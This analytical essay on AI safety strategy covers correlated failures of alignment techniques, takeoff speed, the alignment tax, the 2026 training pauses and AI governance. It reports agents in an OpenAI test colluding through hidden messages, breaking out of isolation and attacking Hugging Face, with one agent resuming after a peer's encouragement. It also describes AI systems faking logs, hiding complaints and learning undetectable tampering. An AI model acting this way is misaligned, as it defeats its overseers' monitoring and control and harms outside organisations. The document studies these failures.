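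- **Bad generalisation.** A model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lesson and behaves badly in new situations.

Their analysis matches these conditions to seven techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, difficult checking, bad generalisation |
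| Learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its teacher | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, difficult checking, bad generalisation; tax unclear |
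| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that go with traits such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | High alignment tax; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | High alignment tax, bad generalisation |

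The three techniques that need few resources and are easy to use with today's models share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds much less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would. Bad generalisation could defeat every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering complement each other best, because together they cover all the other types of failure. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

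Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning about the techniques, and they call the analysis exploratory. They write in their discussion that deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification, but their summary table lists it as vulnerable to neither. The table also can't show how correlated the techniques' failures are. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to early deception, yet one might fail nearly every time it occurs and the other only rarely. And if early deception is very rare, the shared weakness matters little.

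The techniques that require few resources fail together because developers add them to the same basic training method. This part of the finding would probably hold up in a more careful study. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the usual ways.

The two techniques with a high alignment tax have few other weaknesses. Companies are unlikely to accept the tax for fear of falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might develop these techniques, and they consider political action central to getting anyone to accept the tax. The technical layers least likely to fail together with the others may therefore depend on governance or coordination.

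### The break-in at Hugging Face

Dung and Mai did not analyse monitoring and other controls on deployed systems, but they expect these to be valuable layers of defence because they differ so much from training techniques. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had such controls at the time but was not running them on that test.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart and off the internet. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for each other and looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents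 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they wanted to help their "peers".

Three kinds of protection might each have stopped them.

The agents might have behaved better, and some did refuse to take part. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during this kind of task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, with far less shared work to build on. This is a rough guess because the test did not reproduce the whole incident.

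Secure isolation would have kept even badly behaved agents away from Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents got past it by using previously unknown flaws.

Timely monitoring could have caught the agents before they did serious harm. OpenAI has AI systems that read its models' written reasoning and flag suspicious plans, but it did not use them on this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

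Someone would also have had to act on an alert. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents caused an outage a week later. Security staff fixed the immediate problem, but the managers in charge did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI noticed the agents' suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

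Multiplying three average failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger, because the failures were linked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Safety therefore depended more on isolation, and the agents in the test were skilled at finding flaws and unusually persistent. An isolated computer that contains an ordinary model 99% of the time may contain such agents much less often.

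The agents were not independent of each other either. In one case, an agent stopped because it doubted it had permission, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message system during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Hundreds of agents, some with scruples, gave much less protection than they would have if each had decided alone.

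The evidence for what the agents did is better than the evidence for what would have stopped them. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read transcripts, although OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine OpenAI's response or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the estimates about monitoring and better instructions come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI concluded that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another", and has since changed its monitoring and isolation.

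### When one success would be enough

The claim that one success is enough is most credible for a single kind of harm. Better behaviour, isolation and monitoring could each have prevented the break-in because each would have interrupted the same sequence of events. A company can make it more likely that one protection will be enough by having different teams run them, and by deliberately disabling one in a safe setting to see whether the others still prevent the harm. Each protection still needs everything it depends on to be in place. Monitoring, for example, needs someone with the authority and willingness to stop a test.

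It is much harder to believe that one success would be enough for the whole transition, because preventing a takeover by misaligned AI does not prevent other harms, such as theft or abuse of power. The playbook avoids this objection only because it is limited to misaligned AI.

Even against misaligned AI, the big successes need some help from one another:

- An alignment method has to be cheap enough for most developers to use, and the aligned systems have to be able to defend against the others.
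- A careful company keeps its lead only if rivals can't quickly steal its models. It also needs AI that can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous.
- Worldwide standards need tests that can tell which systems are dangerous, which is the checking half of alignment. They also need governments that will enforce them.

Some of this help could be modest. Imperfect security might protect the careful company's lead for long enough if stealing a model took several months. Imperfect standards might still delay the least careful developers while others finish an alignment method. So the playbook is right that partial successes can add up, and work on one condition can be worth funding even if the others aren't perfectly met.

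Having several routes to success protects us less if the same people control them. The leaders of a few companies largely decide whether to use an alignment method, follow voluntary standards, hold back a dangerous model and pay for security. Fear of losing ground to a rival could lead them to refuse all four. A fifth route would add the most if it didn't need their agreement, such as a law that governments can enforce or a defence that other people can run. Under the simple rule that any one route is enough, a funder should improve the strongest, but a weaker route may be the better choice if those leaders can't block it.

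## How takeoff speed and the number of leading developers change the answer

A law that governments can enforce helps only if it takes effect before the danger arises and covers everyone who could cause it. Its value depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and on polarity, meaning whether one developer or many hold the most capable systems. People who disagree about what to work on often make different assumptions about both. In 2014, Bostrom pictured a single project making the jump, which might take only days.

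If one project passes everyone else within weeks, legislatures, courts and treaty negotiators won't have time to act, because they need months or years. The outcome then depends on whether the project's system is aligned. If a dozen developers advance side by side for ten years, all of them have to use alignment methods, rivals have to avoid a war, and society has to cope with the change. But people can also see things go wrong along the way and respond.

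Takeoff speed matters to a funder because what the world looks like shortly before the end determines whether anything besides alignment is worth paying for. One reader of a debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano couldn't see why takeoff speed mattered, because the two seemed to agree about most of the danger and to disagree only about what the world would look like then.

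### Speed decides how much a lead is worth

The same lag between developers produces one dominant project in a fast takeoff and several competitors in a slow one. Suppose the second-best developer is always three months behind the best (an invented figure, like the others in the worked examples). If the takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the second developer starts. If it lasts three years, both are in takeoff for 33 of the leader's 36 months, and others probably join them.

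Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if AI progress accelerates sharply, even small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in power.

A fast takeoff tends to leave one leader and a slow one tends to leave several. The other two combinations need a special explanation. A fast takeoff could have several leaders if the developers were within days of each other, or if a method leaked and they all started at once. A slow takeoff could have one leader if a government took over the field and banned rival developers.

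### The four combinations

If there is only one project and takeoff lasts weeks, alignment is the binding constraint, and somebody has to solve it before takeoff starts. Researchers elsewhere can't help after that, because they have no access to the system and may not know what is happening. Security matters until takeoff starts, since a theft in the month before would create a second project. It also matters who gives the orders, because nobody outside could remove a leader who misused an obedient superintelligence. The single-bottleneck model is closest to right in this case, but it still relies on a decent person being in charge.

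If one project stays ahead for years, it has no rival rushing it, so it can test each generation of its system, let failures happen on a small scale and fix them before it trains the next. Alignment is then more likely to go well, and control over who directs the AI becomes the bottleneck, because the greater danger is that the people in charge never give up their power. Courts, legislators and employees have time to insist on a share of that control, but this gets harder every year as the project needs their cooperation less.

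Several developers could also reach takeoff together. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of imagined futures that the UK Government Office for Science wrote for policymakers, describes something like this. In its "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing. The report doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

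If takeoff lasted weeks, developers would have no time to negotiate or to pass a new alignment method from one to another. Suppose five developers each have an independent 0.8 chance of having an aligned system when takeoff begins, and that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The chance that all five systems are aligned is about 0.33. Raising one developer's chance to 0.85 lifts the total to 0.35, but sharing the improvement with all five lifts it to 0.44. The bottleneck is then coordination, which developers must arrange beforehand, such as by sharing safety methods or agreeing when to stop. If Barak is right that a majority of aligned systems could contain the rest, the odds would be better, provided the defenders had time to act.

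A slow takeoff with many developers leaves the most time to learn. Developers can copy each other's safety methods, governments can pass laws, and people can repair weaknesses in computer networks or public health before somebody exploits them. But time also lets problems build up. Herd's argument that an owner of powerful AI may strike first applies again every year, probably to more owners. A gradual loss of human influence takes years, so it is mostly a danger of slow takeoffs. Coordination is probably the bottleneck here as well, including getting every developer to keep using methods that already exist.

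| | One project far ahead | Several developers close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff in weeks or months** | Alignment of the leader's system, solved before the takeoff | Coordination that developers arranged before the takeoff |
| **Takeoff over years** | Control over who directs the project | Coordination, including adoption of alignment methods by every developer, with society's resilience close behind |

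### Whether institutions can improve in time

Soares's list of things that must go right led one reader to conclude that people should try to make humanity more competent at everything that affects AGI. The reader thought this would normally be close to impossible, but was "only very hard" because getting nearer to AGI should also make it easier for people to reason, argue and plan well.

Another reader thought takeoff speed was the most critical objection. The reader argued that the whole approach is hopeless if less than about three years pass between AI becoming able to improve institutions dramatically and AI becoming an existential danger, because large institutional changes can't happen that quickly even with AI's help.

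Three years is a guess, and some changes take much less. The White House's accord with AI companies came within four months of OpenAI disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack. An inspection agency with trained staff, or a treaty that countries can verify, would usually take longer. But the three-year limit applies to reforms that must wait for better AI. People can start on other reforms now, so a fast takeoff is as much a reason to start early on institutions that take a long time to build as a reason not to build them.

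Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts much of the pessimists' case. He thinks AI systems might seize power abruptly, leaving people little chance to resist. He also expects the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable in years rather than decades, and sees a real chance that it takes only months.

He disagrees about what happens before then. He expects AI to get gradually better at AI research, working much as human researchers do, so he sees no threshold at which a system suddenly becomes able to improve itself. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Aligned systems could demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned system would need for explosive growth. For example, if earlier systems have already fixed the security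 flaws in most of the world's computers, a later misaligned system has fewer machines to take over.

Christiano has written that people could significantly postpone the point at which alignment problems become fatal, "though not indefinitely", partly by building systems with narrow, short-term goals. A reader of Lintz's three pillars concluded that this means there is no fixed date by which humanity needs its hundred points. Early AI could push the date back by making a takeover harder, or it could do damage that leaves people less able to respond.

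This argument assumes that developers will use their AI for alignment as well as capabilities. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model, so these figures may understate the effort. Even so, they suggest that capability research gets most of the benefit.

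### What people learn from failures

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a failed system could take over. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. If Christiano is right, a slower takeoff is more valuable, because it allows more of those experiments.

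But he also expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. He has described how the learning could go wrong if a company trains an AI to write code and judges the code by results, such as how it runs and what users say in the first hour. Some systems score well by faking logs or hiding complaints. Weeks later the company discovers this and uses the incidents as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways the company won't catch. Either way, the problem appears to go away. If the company keeps doing this, the only failures left will be the ones it can't detect or correct.

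One person objected that a company with a misaligned AI is much like one with a dishonest employee. The company suffers the damage itself, so it has a reason to take expensive precautions, unlike a polluter whose emissions mostly harm others. A few incidents would also come to light unless the AI hid them almost perfectly. Another person replied that people discover fraud all the time without losing their trust in everyone they know, and that each company would apply the standard fix, watch the number of incidents fall and move on.

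Christiano thought that companies could probably measure which lesson their systems had learned, but he could easily imagine them failing to get a clear answer, let alone agree on one.

The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face fit the more pessimistic account, because OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and resumed the tests. OpenAI had time for a second chance, which it might not have had in a takeoff lasting weeks, but it took the attack to make OpenAI use it.

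### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

One essay on an AI risk forum challenges the idea that a slow takeoff with many developers is safe. It makes the optimistic assumptions that AI improves smoothly, experiments on near-human systems are reasonably informative, the first superintelligences are somewhat nice, and defensive technology can stop early attempts at explosive growth. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment. The author guesses that most biological humans would then die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

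The argument borrows from the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least some of their lineages will decide to spread as fast as they can. Everyone can tolerate this while the solar system has unclaimed resources, but eventually those run out. If no authority can stop the fastest-growing lineages, natural selection favours whichever minds take the most, and slow, weak humans hold land and energy that those minds could use. AI runs so fast that a single year might contain as much change as hundreds or thousands of human years.

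The author illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a video game in which a stranded player has to build factories on an alien planet to get home. The author tried hard not to harm the native creatures, but the first oil deposit was in the middle of one of their colonies, and a different colony kept attacking an iron mine. It became very easy to think of reasons to wipe that colony out. A game is weak evidence about superintelligence, but the author also cites cases from colonial history, which show that beings with roughly human values can treat weaker groups terribly.

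The most doubtful step is the claim that a single grabby lineage is enough. It would have to outgrow all the systems that opposed it, and Barak's argument about attackers and defenders suggests that this could be hard if the defenders started with most of the computing power. The author accepts that AI systems might foresee the danger and agree to prevent it, but thinks they would have to do so while the systems that cared about the outcome were still dominant. If so, alignment has to be thorough early on, and the aligned systems then have to coordinate. A slow takeoff would give people time to achieve both, but both would still be necessary.

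The author admits to being unsure about all this. One person who replied asks what somebody who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done to ensure that industrialisation went well. They might have guessed that steam would power mills and ships, but not most of what followed, and trying to plan for it all might have made things worse. The replier favours muddling through, but doesn't claim that this makes a good outcome likely.

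### How fast AI is advancing in 2026

The best-known measure of speed is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. GO-Science reports that it rose from about 4 minutes to about 12 hours by February 2026. It dates the 4-minute figure to March 2024, but that figure is for GPT-4, which came out a year earlier, so the rise took about three years and the time horizon doubled in a little under five months on average. GO-Science warns that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability and doesn't mean that AI can work alone for 12 hours in other fields. In May 2026, METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

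Anthropic rates how much AI contributes to its research tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work is at the "collaborates" level or above, and that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

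OpenAI's researchers are relying on AI more as well. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff got access to GPT-6 Astra then, before OpenAI released it in September.

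None of this shows how much faster research is going. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated roughly a doubling at Anthropic in October. That estimate uses a different baseline, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it makes the August reassurance look less secure.

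Research speeds up less than AI's share of the work suggests, partly because people still have to do the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. If review used to take a fifth of the time and AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the job only five times faster until it could do the reviewing too.

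### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their simplest condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, allowing for the fact that good ideas get harder to find
- how much more research effort a more capable AI provides
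- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

Each round of improvement leads to a proportionally faster one if the product is above 1, but the acceleration gradually fades if it is below 1.

They set the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. The second is almost unknown, but it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

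The index rose by 16 points between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

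They call the calculation very rough, and its result depends on which estimates are used. Another estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is the only change, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain per point would be about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

Two researchers at METR write in its *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They are least certain about how better AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress, and they want AI companies to publish more data on it.

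Other economic work has more dramatic results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. This paper isn't fully independent of the one with Cunningham, which Halperin also co-wrote. Six years would be astonishingly fast by ordinary standards, but it would leave time to pass laws in the early part of that period.

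At the slower end, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding AI agents to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

Watching for a visible jump in progress may not reveal in time whether AI development has started to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback much as epidemiologists model a disease, with a number that measures whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. In that model, AI development can start amplifying itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and it can also advance rapidly without amplifying itself.

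### How many developers are near the front

In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were not far behind, at 1,449 and 1,424.

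A leaderboard based on votes on chat answers is weak evidence of which company is best at automating AI research, and it leaves out models that companies keep for internal use.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so many more people have models slightly behind the best ones. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% on this measure, up from 0.5% in August 2024. GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier until 2030 while less advanced capabilities become widely available. The thousands of people who will be able to run last year's best model therefore change the coordination problem more than a fifth or sixth company near the frontier would.

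### Which combination the evidence favours

This evidence favours a slow takeoff with several developers. Capabilities have risen steeply but fairly steadily, no company has gained a lead that others can't close, and by the best available calculation the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. But all of this evidence comes from AI research in which people still review the work, so it is weak evidence about what happens when they stop.

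One scenario in the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is that AI improves gradually and predictably, then jumps to superintelligence. The hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet far more competent than people. After several years of smooth progress among competing developers, a funder could conclude that coordination was the bottleneck, then find that the last stage depended on whether one system was aligned.

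An early sign of such a shift might be one company speeding up while its rivals don't. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is larger than OpenAI's estimate of its own, but the measures differ and both are uncertain, so this is a faint signal at most. Still, if a leader doubles its pace, a rival that stays three months behind will trail by as much capability as a six-month gap used to mean.

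A funder can compare spending on alignment with spending on the other conditions without being sure which combination of takeoff speed and number of developers is coming. Suppose that in a fast takeoff by one project, alignment has a 0.2 chance of success, and the other conditions have a 0.8 chance of being met if it succeeds. In a slow takeoff with many developers, the figures are 0.7 and 0.4. Raising alignment's chance by one percentage point then raises the overall chance of success by 0.8 points in the fast world and 0.4 in the slow one. Raising the chance for the other conditions by one point adds 0.2 and 0.7. If both improvements cost the same, alignment is the better purchase only when the fast world has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. If that chance is one in ten, the expected gain is 0.44 points from alignment and 0.65 from the other conditions.

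## Inventing an alignment method and getting it used

When several developers are close in capability, an alignment method protects people only if every developer whose system could cause a catastrophe uses it. Researchers have to invent a method that works, and then those developers have to apply it before their systems become dangerous.

Even if each of five developers has an independent 0.8 chance of having an aligned system, as in the earlier example, the chance that all five do is only about 0.33. If Barak is right that a large majority of aligned systems could contain the rest, and four out of five is enough, the chance rises to about 0.74. Developers watch each other, though, so one refusal may lead to others.

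### The alignment tax

Christiano's work suggests two ways to deal with the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system. Researchers can reduce the tax, or other people can get developers to accept it through norms, laws and agreements between rivals.

Casper worries that the tax may be high and may make developers who accept it uncompetitive. Careful companies would then lose customers, staff and influence, leaving careless ones to build the most powerful systems.

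Suppose a new method delays a model's release by three months. A developer with a six-month lead over its closest rival can use the method and still release three months ahead. A developer with a one-month lead would release two months behind, so it refuses to use the method. If researchers cut the delay to two weeks, the second developer would still release about two weeks ahead, so it accepts.

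The rival's own delay matters as much as the developer's. A developer's lead after using the method is

new lead = old lead − own delay + rival's delay

If both developers use the method and lose the same three months, the one-month lead survives. So research works on the second term and coordination works on the third. Each can fall short when the two together would be enough:

| Old lead | Own delay | Rival's delay | New lead | Decision |
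|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | None | 3 months | Use the method |
| 1 month | 3 months | None | 2 months behind | Refuse |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | None | About 2 weeks | Use the method |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 weeks | About 2 weeks behind | Refuse |
| 1 month | 2 months | None | 1 month behind | Refuse |
| 1 month | 2 months | 6 weeks | About 2 weeks | Use the method |

This assumes that developers care only about staying ahead and know how far ahead they are. But a developer that fears losing control of its own system might accept falling a few weeks behind, and one that hears a false rumour about a rival might refuse any delay despite a comfortable lead. Better information about the danger or about rivals can therefore change a developer's decision even when the tax stays the same.

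Norms can also offset the tax by giving developers something in return, such as an advantage in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the effect "cool" but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whatever they think of them. He also objects that Anthropic tries to lead on capabilities to lead on safety, and so pushes its rivals to compete on both. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

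### A promise that depended on other developers

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It attributed the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an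 executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
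- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises closely match the worked example. Under the policy, the developer with the six-month lead delays, and so does the developer whose rivals have all accepted the tax. A developer with a one-month lead and a careless rival makes no promise to delay, and outside help matters most in that case. The third promise has an explicit cost limit.

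Anthropic kept some internal checks. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. This makes the argument harder to use casually, but it leaves the decision inside the company.

When readers asked whether the company could still pause in other cases, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could do so whenever it thought this appropriate, and said this had always been true. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains the three promises, along with a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover. Because this is a statement of intent, a rival could not rely on it when deciding whether to pause as well.

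### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was because developers weren't confident that the others would follow. Three years later, two of the leading companies paused without an agreement.

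OpenAI paused training first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations in separate tests, also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

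Both companies changed how they work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

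OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). This pause also followed a series of security failures, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. By the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause was over, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

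Anthropic's largest pause came on 30 November, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones.

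A delay in training matters more to the race than a delay in release. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but its staff may still be able to use the model to build the next one. Starting the next model six weeks late shortens the company's lead by six weeks, unless its rivals also slow down.

Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. In a scenario posted on an AI risk forum, Anthropic lost perhaps $2 billion of its valuation per day during a forced delay, then reached for the cheapest fixes that would let it continue. One day's trading is weak evidence against that scenario, because Anthropic had been publicly traded for only eleven days, during which its value had fallen from a peak of $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, and investors may have expected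 the pause to be short.

### How a rival can tell who has paid

A developer will rely on a rival's delay only if it can verify it. Lawfare argues that an effective pause has to be collective and verifiable. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could help verify a pause. Anthropic promised in September to accept them, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require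 narrow redactions. METR can question these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the deepest. Evaluators on the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level. Evaluators on the second level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

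CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the companies they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to soften its criticism.

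So far the arrangement has informed the public about one company more than it has reassured that company's rivals. If the same evaluators worked inside every leading developer, they could confirm that each developer had adopted a method or stopped a training run, without publishing any technical details.

### The accord and the laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September, could spread that practice. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its pledge risks only its reputation.

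An executive order from June shows how hard it is to impose even a modest obligation on the AI industry. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft gave the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. Trump delayed signing it after the industry, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, objected, and the final order allows 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as asking for a month of access.

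In the worked example, a delay that applies to everyone leaves every lead unchanged, so developers who cared only about their position should not have minded 90 days. Their objections suggest that they also care about lost revenue, foreign competitors outside the order, or government involvement itself. A common rule removes the disadvantage of being the only careful developer, but delay still has other drawbacks. The 30 days may not add any delay if officials examine a model while the company is still testing it.

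Several governments have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. GovAI writes that companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three. A practice that one careful company adopts can therefore become an obligation for the rest, which is perhaps the best argument for voluntary policies.

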